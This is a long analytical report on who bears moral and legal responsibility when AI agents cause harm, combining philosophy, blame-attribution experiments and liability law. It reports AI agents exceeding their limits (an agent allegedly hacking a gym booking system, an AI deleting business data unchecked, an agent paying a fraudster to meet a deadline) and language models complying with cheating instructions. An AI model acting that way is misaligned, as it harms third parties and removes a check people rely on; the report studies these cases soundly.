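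Earlier fault is the only one of the four connections that is enough for blame, and it probably covers most real cases. But it doesn't cover cases where everyone was careful. Suppose the firm tested its agent on thousands of suspicious calls, and the agent always refused to pay. The laboratory that trained the model found no sign that it would put speed before safety, and the clerk followed her instructions. The agent still paid the fraudster. None of these people seems to deserve blame, yet it would be strange if they could all tell the tenant that the matter had nothing to do with them.

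### Role and supervision

On February 14, 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Google admitted that it bore "some responsibility". That May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the car died. Tesla expressed sympathy but stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Google promised to update its car's software, and Tesla promised to make its sensors better at detecting moving objects in strong sunlight.

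Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks that either answer can be right, depending on who is supervising the car. Nyholm sorts agents by what they can do:

| Kind of agency | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursue a goal in response to its surroundings | A robot that finds objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket |
| Principled | Pursue a goal within rules | A footballer who tries to score without fouling |
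| Supervised and deferential | Do this under an authority that can stop it or take over | A self-driving car, or a small child with its parents |
| Responsible | Understand criticism, and defend or change its conduct by appeal to principles | A normal adult |

A supervised agent may be acting for itself or for its supervisor. A child who plays with her toys while her father watches is acting for herself. If he tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, Nyholm considers the raking a collaboration, even though she does most of the work. A self-driving car on its way to the shops is more like the child raking leaves, because somebody else chose the destination.

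Responsibility in such collaborations does not depend on how much of the work each party does. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery is the adult's idea, but the child holds the gun and does nearly everything, while the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. The adult is plainly the one responsible. By the same reasoning, a driver who supervises a car on autopilot is responsible for how it drives. If engineers monitor the car and keep adjusting its software to suit their own judgement, they are the more natural candidates for responsibility.

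Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees about who is responsible in these cases but denies that the human and the car are collaborating. Two people who go for a walk together differ from two strangers walking side by side. According to Michael Bratman, people act together only if each intends that they do so, each intends to fit their plans to the other's, and both know all this. A car can take its passenger home without intending that the two of them go home together. Some accounts are stricter, such as Margaret Gilbert's, on which people who share an intention acquire obligations to each other. A minimal agent cannot have such obligations.

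Köhler thinks that people simply use such machines as instruments, as they use horses for travel and dogs for finding drugs. There are already norms for this. Someone who sells an attack dog has to train it properly, warn the buyer about the risks and make sure the buyer can handle it. The police officer who takes it on patrol has to keep it away from bystanders. If a dog and an unpredictable machine each have a five per cent chance of hurting somebody, it makes no moral difference which one the officer uses. AI designers should meet stricter norms than dog breeders, because they have much more control over how their product behaves.

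Köhler's account works better for cars because it doesn't require guessing what a car intends. An AI agent that can discuss a task with the clerk and revise its plans to fit hers comes closer to meeting Bratman's conditions, and "instrument" is an awkward term for it because it can object to instructions. The choice of account makes little difference to the tenant, since under either one she would turn to the people who set the agent to work and could have stopped it.

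Answerability raises a more serious difficulty. Nyholm's "responsible" agents are those that can defend their acts with reasons, and an answerable AI could do much of this. If people were responsible for a car only because it cannot give such reasons, their responsibility would shrink as AI systems became better at explaining themselves. But the bank robbery example suggests that people would remain responsible. If the child were a fifteen-year-old who could explain every decision, the teenager might share the blame, but the adult would still be responsible for planning the robbery.

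Nyholm would identify the most responsible human by asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who broadly understands how it works. Ownership matters too. For the lost deposit, the answers are different people. The clerk started the agent, the software firm could have stopped it, and the laboratory shaped its general preferences. Nobody was watching this payment. Nyholm admits that such cases are hard. Even with a self-driving car, the traveller may choose the destination while the company decides how to get there.

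Accountability is even harder to assign when AI agents talk to strangers. Shapira and colleagues, whose test agents took instructions from people who did not own them, leave open whether the owner, the person who triggered the harm or the organisation that deployed the agent should be responsible. They raise the same question about the developers whose software gave an agent unrestricted access to its computer. They suggest that builders and deployers should at least state what human oversight exists, what it can plausibly achieve and how it may still fail. This would not settle every dispute, but each party would know its responsibilities before any harm occurred.

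The tenant can tell from a person's role whether it was their job to prevent her loss, but not whether they did it badly. Köhler accepts that if everyone took due care and the risk was low enough, the harm was an accident and nobody is responsible. Nyholm allows for real responsibility gaps when people lose control of a machine altogether. In the case of the careful software firm, then, we can identify the people with the duty by their supervisory role, but that doesn't settle what they owe if they fulfilled it.

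### Benefit and prior control

The firm chose to run the service and makes money from it. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, warns that computing professionals can exploit uncertainty about responsibility by accepting praise for what their systems achieve while deflecting demands to repair the damage. If the firm advertises the 199,980 refunds a year that reach the right account, it seems unfair for it to bear no responsibility for the twenty that don't.

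Assigning responsibility by benefit alone would spread it too widely. A pensioner whose fund owns shares in the software firm benefits but may not know that the firm exists, and most tenants benefit by getting their deposits back sooner. Unlike these people, the laboratory and the firm had control earlier on. Goetze points out that even when a model learns for itself, professionals choose its training data, define its measure of success and decide when the training is finished. Someone who exposes other people to a known risk for their own gain has a good reason to pay if the harm occurs, even if taking the risk was sensible.

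It is less obvious who should pay. Nyholm discusses a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin to make all users of automated cars contribute through a tax or compulsory insurance. All users create the same risk, and only luck determines whose car hits somebody, so Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think it would be unfair to put the whole burden on the unlucky user.

The same approach could work for refunds. If the service misdirects 20 of 200,000 deposits a year, and the average deposit is £1,000, a charge of 10p on each refund would cover the £20,000 lost. Nyholm doubts that a scheme like this would satisfy people who want to see somebody punished. It probably would not, but the tenant would have her money. She might still never hear from anyone involved in losing it, because an insurance payment gives nobody a reason to apologise.

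### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Williams called the driver's feeling "agent-regret", the special sorrow of someone who has innocently caused a disaster. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, uses the same story to argue that the driver is in one sense responsible for the death, although nobody should blame him.

Kiener calls this sense "strict moral answerability". A person has it if two clauses are true:

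- the causation clause: the person caused the harm, or causally contributed to it;
- the obligation clause: the person had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener's driver has a duty to answer for hitting the child because everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians. He has this duty even though he fulfilled that obligation completely. The duty is "strict" in the same sense as strict liability, the legal rule that can make people liable without fault. But strict liability concerns conviction, punishment or compensation, and proof of care is no defence to it, whereas Kiener's driver can avoid blame by showing that he was careful.

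The child's parents are entitled to ask the driver what happened. He has to acknowledge his part in it, explain what he did and assure them that he took care. A short answer, or in some cases an apology, may be enough. He owes them this even if they already know he was driving carefully, because they may need to hear it from him.

Kiener's argument for this starts from John Gardner's idea that when people fail to do what they have reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who should take his children to the beach today but cannot has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to say sorry. The driver had every reason to avoid hitting a child, and despite his precautions he hit one. If he dismissed this as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would be treating the parents with contempt and adding to their injury. Answering them is at least part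 of the next best thing. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but says the argument is not conclusive.

Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, arguing that people are answerable for what reflects their judgement. A harm reflects a person's judgement if they still endorse the reason for acting that way, or if it would make sense for them to look back at the decision and resolve to decide differently. The driver sees no reason to run over children, and he has nothing to correct because he drove well.

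This disagreement is partly about what the parents are asking. If they want the driver's reason for hitting her, he has none to give, but he is the right person to tell them what he was doing and whether he was being careful. Shoemaker could accept that he should talk to the parents, and call this a duty of ordinary decency that arises after the accident. But decency also requires something of a bystander who saw the crash, and the driver plainly owes the parents more. Kiener can explain the difference by pointing out that the driver caused the death, and this explanation matters more than whether what he owes is called "responsibility."

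### From one driver to a crowd

Kiener then replaces the lorry with an autonomous vehicle. Carol designed its software to speed up when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Either different software or different tyres would have prevented the crash.

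Kiener thinks that Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer, as do any testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants who contributed to the crash and had an obligation to guard against it. Someone who contributed only a little still owes an answer, although the duty may be less pressing. But only an actual contribution counts. If Carol had instead built a faulty backup system that would have crashed the car but was never used, she would not owe the victims an answer.

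On this account, AI creates an "abundance" of responsibility where others see a gap. This abundance poses a dilemma, because there are too many people for victims to hold everyone answerable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that somebody should volunteer. By declaring that they take responsibility, they permit others to hold them answerable, so nobody has to single them out unfairly. Kiener's later book, *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025), draws on a comparable practice in international law, in which a state waives its immunity and so lets a foreign court hear a claim it could not otherwise hear.

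Volunteers are useful, but the tenant should not have to wait for one. It is not arbitrary to choose the party with the best records and the power to change the service, which in her case is the software firm. *When to fill responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) proposes six conditions for filling a gap. Two of them are that there are reasons to call on a specifiable person and that no other means would achieve the good in question. In the case of the deposit, these conditions would favour demanding an explanation from the firm, since nobody else has the whole record, but not demanding money if insurance had already repaid the tenant.

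There can be many duties to answer for a harm and still too little blame. Kiener anticipates this objection and asks why anyone would still need blame once there was a fair practice of answering. Blame may follow if the answers reveal a fault, but people should not start by looking for it. This is persuasive in the lorry driver's case. If he was careful and tells the parents so, they may have no further use for blame, though they will still grieve. The argument is less persuasive in the tenant's case, because the firm could give her a full and honest answer without compensating her for the £1,000 she lost.

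### Moral entanglement

Goetze's account requires more. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy into his cousin's lap at a family dinner. The child's parents are not to blame, but people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only told the child off, as a diner at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

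Goetze explains this with "moral entanglement". The parents have done so much to shape the child that nobody can say exactly where their agency ends and his begins. The boundary is also unclear between an owner and a dog that bites, and between an employee and her company when it pollutes. People entangled with a harm have reason to take on some of the duties they would have if they were to blame for it.

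Goetze argues that AI developers are entangled with their systems because their choices are built into how the systems respond. They are also in the best position to anticipate and correct harmful behaviour. When a system does harm, even if no human is to blame, its developers should apologise, offer compensation where possible, help the victims understand what happened and change the system or their own procedures. By the same reasoning, developers may take some credit when a system does good, as a dog's owner may when the dog rescues a stranger.

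This gives the tenant nearly everything she could want. The weak point is that Goetze ties the strength of the duty to how central the connection is to a person's identity. On this account, parents owe more than citizens because being a parent usually matters more to people than their nationality does. But an engineer who sees her job as a way to pay the rent should not owe the tenant less than a colleague who is devoted to the work. A better measure seems to be what each of them decided about the agent.

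Goetze also concentrates on individual professionals, but companies have most of the money and most of the power to change the service. An engineer can explain and apologise, but she can't reasonably be expected to refund deposits from her salary. The duty to compensate therefore fits the firm better, and a stronger basis for it is that the firm profits from a risk it chose to create.

### Child, animal, employee or corporation?

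AI developers are often compared to parents, who answer for children too young to bear blame. The comparison fits only in part, because parents have limited control over a child's character, do not sell the child's services, and hope the child will eventually answer for itself. Developers have more control and a commercial motive, so they should owe more than parents do.

An animal can act on its own and do harm without being to blame, and its owner has to deal with the consequences. Unlike an animal, an answerable AI could explain why it acted and respond to criticism of its explanation.

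An employee can be both answerable and accountable. If a human bookkeeper had paid the fraudster so that she could finish by five, she could explain herself and would also be to blame. Her employer might also owe compensation, even if it had been careful. The comparison shows that an employer still has duties when the person who made the mistake can explain it. It is misleading if it suggests that an AI which can explain itself can also be sacked, shamed or sued in a way that matters to it.

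A corporation can give reasons, bear blame and pay. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that a corporation's voting procedures can commit it to acts that none of its members directly supports. However, it always has members who take part in what it does and feel the effects of a fine. An autonomous machine has people who built it, but perhaps nobody who takes part in a particular decision.

An AI that is only answerable may be most like a nine-year-old whose mother sends her to pay a bill in cash. The girl hands the envelope to a man with an official-looking badge. She can explain why she trusted him, and she can see that she should have asked at the counter. Her explanation helps her mother understand what happened and give better instructions next time, but the bill is still unpaid, and her mother should be the one to settle it with the shop.

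### One lost deposit, three kinds of AI

The table applies these grounds to the payment the agent made so as to finish by five. The software firm and the laboratory were careful, so neither is to blame. In the first row the agent is only a tool, so it paid without recognising any reason not to.

| Status of the AI | What the developer owes | What the operator owes | What the AI owes |
|---|---|---|---|
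| Tool | An account of how it trained and tested the model, and a correction if one is possible | An explanation from its records, an apology, a share of the tenant's loss and a better check on payments | Nothing |
| Answerable only | The same, plus work to make the AI's stated reasons reliable | The same, plus a way for the clerk or tenant to question the AI and compare its reply with the records | Its reasons for paying, and a change of practice now that those reasons have proved bad |
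| Fully accountable | An account of its own work, and a correction if the AI agrees or others have a right to insist | An account of why it gave the AI this power, and any compensation that the AI cannot pay | Its reasons, an apology and redress from its own funds; it also deserves blame |

The letting agency's duty is the simplest and does not depend on the AI. The agency owed the tenant her deposit before anything went wrong and has not yet returned it. Whether the agency can recover the money from the software firm is a separate matter. The clerk owes the tenant only a truthful account of what she did.

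An answerable AI has duties that a tool does not, but the people involved keep all of theirs. The developer's and operator's existing duties rest on what they did, chose and gained, not on the machine's inability to explain itself. The developer and operator also take on new duties, because an AI that gives false reasons can mislead everyone about the cause of the harm.

If the agent were fully accountable, it would be harder to say what people would still be accountable for. A firm is usually right to trust a competent and honest accountant because she is reliable. Such justified trust may be why full accountability seems to relieve the people behind a machine, but a firm that hired a known swindler could not defend itself by pointing out that he was a fully accountable adult.

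### Is responsibility a fixed sum?

List has warned that the humans involved may not bear as much responsibility as a person would have borne for doing what the AI did. This is true, but it is a problem only if there ought to be that much responsibility. When a careful developer's system does harm, there may be less blame to share out than if a human had done the same thing on purpose, though people often talk as if each harm came with a set amount.

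The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that responsibility is not "cut up, like a pie". Suppose two assassins fire at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Each assassin is fully responsible for the death, even though the other also fired. If Zimmerman is right, an accountable AI would be an additional responsible party, and its accountability alone would not reduce anyone else's responsibility.

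Cases in which both bullets are needed are harder. The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that people are responsible in proportion to their causal contribution. The size of that contribution depends on what it means to cause something. If it means transferring energy, each assassin contributes less when neither bullet would have been enough alone. If it means making a difference, each contributes more, because the victim would have lived if either of them had not fired. Kiener thinks the assassins would have to answer for the death on either theory, and that at most the strength of that duty varies.

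Compensation, by contrast, is a fixed sum. The tenant lost £1,000, so if the agent could repay £600, other people would owe her at most £400. Much of the pie's appeal probably comes from thinking about money. But she may also need an explanation from the laboratory about the model's training and another from the firm about its checks, and receiving the first does not reduce her need for the second.

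### Which gaps an answerable AI narrows

An answerable AI would do most to narrow the moral accountability gap, one of the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. Kiener distinguishes answering for an action from explaining it in detail, so a developer can answer for its own conduct without being able to say why the model trusted a caller who got the address wrong. The AI could supply that explanation if its stated reasons were its real ones, which is not yet a safe assumption. The firm would still have to say why it let a machine make such decisions, because the AI did not make that choice.

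The public accountability gap would narrow less. If an AI refused someone's benefit claim, it might explain that a missing signature counted as a failure to cooperate. But a court or parliament would also want to know why the agency adopted that rule, and officials would have to defend it.

The culpability gap would remain, because an AI's reasons cannot make a careful person blameworthy. But those reasons could help identify someone who was careless. If the agent says it hurried because its instructions were to finish by five, the next person to question is whoever wrote the instructions.

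The effect on the active responsibility gap would be small. An agent that could discuss the risks of its work might warn an engineer about them, but she would have to ask it before the service opened and be willing to act on its answer.

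## Do people blame humans less when an AI seems to act for itself?

The software firm may owe the tenant an explanation and a share of her £1,000, but she will ask for them only if she thinks the firm is responsible. If she blames the bookkeeping agent instead, the firm may face few consequences.

In experiments, whether people blame a human less depends on what the autonomous AI is compared with. People seem to see it as something between a tool and a colleague. They blame a user less when an AI works out a harmful method for itself than when it follows the user's orders, but they blame a commander more for a crime by an AI pilot than for the same crime by a human pilot.

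### When the AI chooses the method

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave each of about 160 British and American participants one of three versions of a story about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| What happens in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
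|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides by itself both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |

Most of the 37-point drop in the user's blame seems right, since ordering a theft is much worse than asking for money. More surprisingly, the user's blame fell no further when the AI also chose the goal. Perhaps participants thought anyone who runs such a system accepts some of the risk.

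Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack. Participants gave the human 94 for this decision, compared with 74 for the AI in the original version. The difference was larger when the hacker was explicitly ordered to hack and obeyed, with 87 for a human and 47 for an AI. People may assume that a human can refuse an order and an AI cannot, although some AI agents do refuse.

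### When a human and a machine share control

In the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, neither the car nor its driver noticed a truck. Rumours soon spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of it. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked whether people generally blame the human in such cases.

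In one study, participants judged crashes involving cars with a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to watch and step in. In one kind of crash, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. The 786 participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on blame and causal responsibility, whichever was the main driver. A follow-up with 382 people found a similar difference. The machine's average rating was 76 when it drove alone and 60 when a human was supposed to be watching it.

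When only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian, people blamed humans and machines about equally, so they were not simply more lenient toward machines. The difference in blame also disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The machine's ratings combined the car with its manufacturer, so they don't show how much of the reduction in blame applied to the company. They also don't show whether a person who is only watching has enough control to deserve so much blame.

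But people seem to blame a human less when the human has handed over a task completely. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) found that people blamed the user of a self-driving car less than a driver who caused identical harm. They also blamed soldiers less for harm caused by robots that had taken over their duties than for harm the soldiers caused themselves. As the human became less involved, people shifted the blame to other parties.

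Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. They told 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany that a general had sent out either an experienced human pilot or an AI that could make its own decisions. Participants rated moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

In all three countries, participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, and held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human. The general's rating rose by between 0.58 standard deviations (United States) and 0.73 (Germany), a medium-sized effect. The pilot's fell by between 0.62 (United States) and 1.22 (Germany). The average of the two ratings hardly changed. Participants still held the general less responsible for the AI's crime than they held a human pilot for committing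 the same crime.

These participants' average rating for the AI pilot was above the middle of the scale, though not clearly so in Japan. This contrasts with Sparrow's claim that people typically balk at the idea of a morally responsible machine.

### Does blame for the AI come out of the humans' share?

People asked to divide 100% of the responsibility can blame the AI only by blaming somebody else less. This matters a good deal in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), because its experiments used both fixed totals like this one and open totals.

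In one experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, then divided a fixed total of responsibility among those involved. For some of them, Joo named the AI Tony and described him as a fun-loving guitarist who could make intentional decisions. These participants gave Tony 10% of the responsibility and the company 23%, while the others gave the nameless AI 6% and the company 29%. The differences in the AI's share and the company's share were both only just statistically significant on a lenient one-sided test.

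In another experiment, 163 people rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 1 to 7. The stories included an AI that put high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. Giving the AI a name, a dog and a favourite film raised its average blame from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's average blame also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, but that increase could be due to chance. The drop in the company's blame in the Tony experiment may therefore be partly due to the answer format.

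But people sometimes blame humans less even when nothing forces them to. Carro and Lagnado used the same story, in which the user asks only for money, but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system, although the user had done the same thing. The two figures come from separate groups, so part of the difference could be due to who took part.

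In a further version of the story, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests. Participants blamed the user even less, although this version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI barely changed.

So when people blame an AI, they don't always blame the humans less. But in both of these versions, people blamed the user less when the list of parties was longer, while they blamed the AI about as much as before. If philosophers such as Zimmerman are right that responsibility is not a fixed sum, a longer list is not in itself a reason to blame the user less.

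### When the AI cannot bear the blame

Courts cannot find an AI at fault, because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated who gets the AI's share of the fault when jurors must assign it to someone else.

In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in two of four cases, which included a leaked manuscript and an AI that deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the operator and the AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. One juror assigned it 65% because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another assigned the AI 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only if the operator's settings allowed it.

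The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had given identical answers in the manuscript case now disagreed.

| | Victim | Operator | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
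| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the operator, as a court might if the AI were the operator's employee. Juror B raised everyone's share in proportion. Juror C reduced the operator's share and blamed the victim much more.

Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 of the verdicts that Nguyen and colleagues analysed. In 71 of these, jurors later shifted at least some of the AI's share of the blame to the user or the victim. Most of these shifts were roughly proportional, like juror B's, but in 26 verdicts the user or victim received more than a proportional share. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely answer such a question the same way twice.

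The shift can cost a victim money, because the American rule of comparative negligence reduces her compensation by her share of the fault. Juror C's second answer would cost a victim who had lost $100,000 an extra $15,000, although her conduct had not changed.

### How the people who lose out respond

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) let people respond to decisions that affected their own money, whereas jurors judge other people's losses. In a German laboratory, 149 participants solved puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a stranger's bonus. For about half of them the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an equally accurate algorithm. The stranger could then raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to €4.

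When the stranger lost the bonus because of the chooser's own wrong answer, the stranger still added an average of 85 cents to the chooser's pay. When the algorithm got it wrong, the stranger added €1.30. With a human delegate, the amounts were 73 cents when the chooser got it wrong and 83 cents when the delegate did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

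That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. They didn't directly test the difference between the 45-cent benefit of using a machine and the 10-cent benefit of using a person. The strangers also set their amounts for every possible outcome before they knew which one had occurred, so nobody was reacting to an actual loss. The choosers apparently didn't expect leniency, since they were not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm.

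Real anger can be much less measured. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) treats the vandalism as an extreme example of how the public reacts to harm by automated systems. As far as these accounts go, the attackers were not Herzberg's relatives, so the attacks are weak evidence of how victims behave.

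### Are people blaming the right party?

Jurors and participants in online experiments can be wrong about who is responsible. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that when a robot causes harm and no one is clearly to blame, people's wish to punish someone does not justify punishing anybody.

Popular judgements may still be some evidence of responsibility. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense, and a judgement that many people share may reflect a real difference between two cases. One check is whether the detail that changed people's answers also changed anyone's control or knowledge. A user who orders a hack knows the AI will try to hack, while a user who asks for money may not, so people are right to treat them differently. But naming an AI Tony does not reduce the company's control over it, and describing the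 software as two parts does not change what the user knew.

Some patterns of blame are hard to defend on any theory. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a robot somewhat less than a human or a company for the same act. People also blamed the robot less when its act did harm than when it did none, but they tended to blame the human and the company more when the outcome was worse.

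The experiments are better evidence of whom people will blame. Danaher's retribution gap depends on the claim that people want to hold somebody responsible even when a machine did the harm, and Kneer and Christen's results support that claim. Joo's results, if they hold up, also suggest that a firm could benefit from giving its bookkeeping agent a first name and a cheerful personality. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes scapegoating as knowingly misplacing blame, so this would be scapegoating only if the firm understood what it was doing, though the tenant would be no better off if it didn't.

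### Does delegation weaken people's own sense of responsibility?

People who use an AI might also hold *themselves* less responsible. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied whether people cheat more when they delegate to an AI. In one experiment, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple computer program report them.

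About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. When people had to tell the program which number to report for each roll, 75% asked for honest reports. When they chose a set of examples for it to learn from, about 50% chose the honest set. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. The 15% figure looks worse because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, but the main result held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who delegated.

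Vague instructions evidently make it easier for people to profit from a lie without lying themselves, but they may not make people feel less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility and found no clear pattern in the answers.

People also did not ask for much more cheating when they delegated to an AI rather than a human. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both, about a quarter of the instructions called for some cheating, with no significant difference between the two. In a similar experiment on tax, 695 people wanted AI agents to declare 83% of their income on average and human agents to declare 85%.

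The delegates differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-rolling one. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but a machine that obeys an order a human assistant would have refused removes a check on the person giving it.

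Many of the participants were responsible for the cheating, whatever they felt about it. When the researchers showed the sets of examples to a separate group, the most common prediction of how the program would behave was correct. A participant who chose the set that reported a six every time could therefore expect the program to lie, and could have chosen another set. She meets both the knowledge and control conditions, even though she never typed a false number. The letting agency's manager would be in the same position if he told the bookkeeping agent to keep as many deposits as it could and left the reasons up to it.

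## Whom does the law hold liable when an AI agent causes harm?

A court can order someone to repay a lost deposit without finding that anyone deserves blame. When an AI agent causes harm, the court can hold only people and companies liable, because the agent is not a legal person. It is much less clear which of them is liable, and if nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, the victim may have to bear the loss.

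The letting agency's tenant has an easy claim, because the agency still owes her the deposit and she does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The agency will find it harder to recover the money from the software firm.

A victim who has no contract with anyone involved is in a weaker position. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. The person who lost the spot could sue the user or the developer for negligence, argue that the agent was a defective product, or argue that whoever deployed the agent should be liable for its acts as an employer is for an employee's.

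### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. One American test of reasonable care, which Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, applies to AI, takes its name from the judge Learned Hand. It compares the cost of a precaution with the harm that the precaution could be expected to prevent. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

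B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is how much the precaution would reduce the probability of that loss.

In the refund service, checking the name on each account would cut misdirected payments from 20 in 200,000 to two, which lowers the risk to each payment by 9 in 100,000. If the average deposit is £1,000, each check prevents an expected loss of 9p. A firm is therefore negligent if it skips the check when it costs 5p, but not when it costs 15p, even though the firm knows that about twenty payments will be misdirected.

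Negligence law applies the same test to developers, operators and users. A developer can be negligent in how it trains a model, an operator in what it lets the model do, and a user in what they ask for. Herbosch argues that it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable when a doctor relies on an AI tool knowing its error rate.

A negligence claim fails when nobody could reasonably have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred, because nobody had a reason to take precautions against it. This is the closest legal equivalent to the gap that Matthias described. But courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact sequence of events. If the developer of the Australian agent knew that its agents tend to work around obstacles, it need not have predicted that this one would hack a gym.

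Victims can also find it hard to prove that the carelessness caused their loss. Suppose the firm wrongly skipped a cheaper check that would have stopped only 8 of the 20 mistakes. Each victim can show a 40% chance that the check would have prevented her loss. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so all 20 would lose their cases.

In some medical cases, courts avoid this result by awarding damages for a "loss of chance", which equal the harm multiplied by the probability that the doctor's mistake caused it. Herbosch suggests doing the same for AI. Each victim would then receive £400, and the firm would pay £8,000, which is what its carelessness cost. But eight people would get less than they deserve, and twelve would get money for a loss that the check would not have prevented.

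Courts can sometimes infer fault without examining how an AI system works. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The inference is harder when an AI agent acts on a forged email, because there is no agreed standard for which emails a competent agent should treat as suspicious.

### Defective products

Product liability is mainly a way to hold the developer liable. American law separates manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its design, from design defects, where the maker could reasonably have made the whole product safer. A car with a cracked sensor has a manufacturing defect, and its maker is liable however careful it was. But if the car's software mistakes fog for a clear road, the error probably comes from training. As Herbosch explains, courts usually treat such errors as design defects,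 so the victim has to show that a safer design was reasonably possible. This is close to having to prove negligence, and these claims fail in much the same cases as negligence claims.

Developers also have a duty to warn users about risks. But they cannot warn of dangers they do not know about, and a warning to the user would not have helped the person who lost a place in the class.

American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, to which strict product liability did not apply, but that is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who used a chatbot and later died, a federal court in Florida let several claims about the chatbot's design go forward in 2025. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the ruling did not decide the merits or adopt any general doctrine about what an AI intends.

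European law will soon be clearer, when the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the product liability rules of 1985. The directive counts software as a product, and according to DataGuidance's *EU*, its recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May, but many summaries still give 9 December. The old rules therefore still apply in the first week of December 2026, and they will continue to cover products already on the market.

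Under the new directive, a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. If technical complexity makes these excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. However, a manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence might cover an AI agent's unforeseeable behaviour, although member states can restrict the defence.

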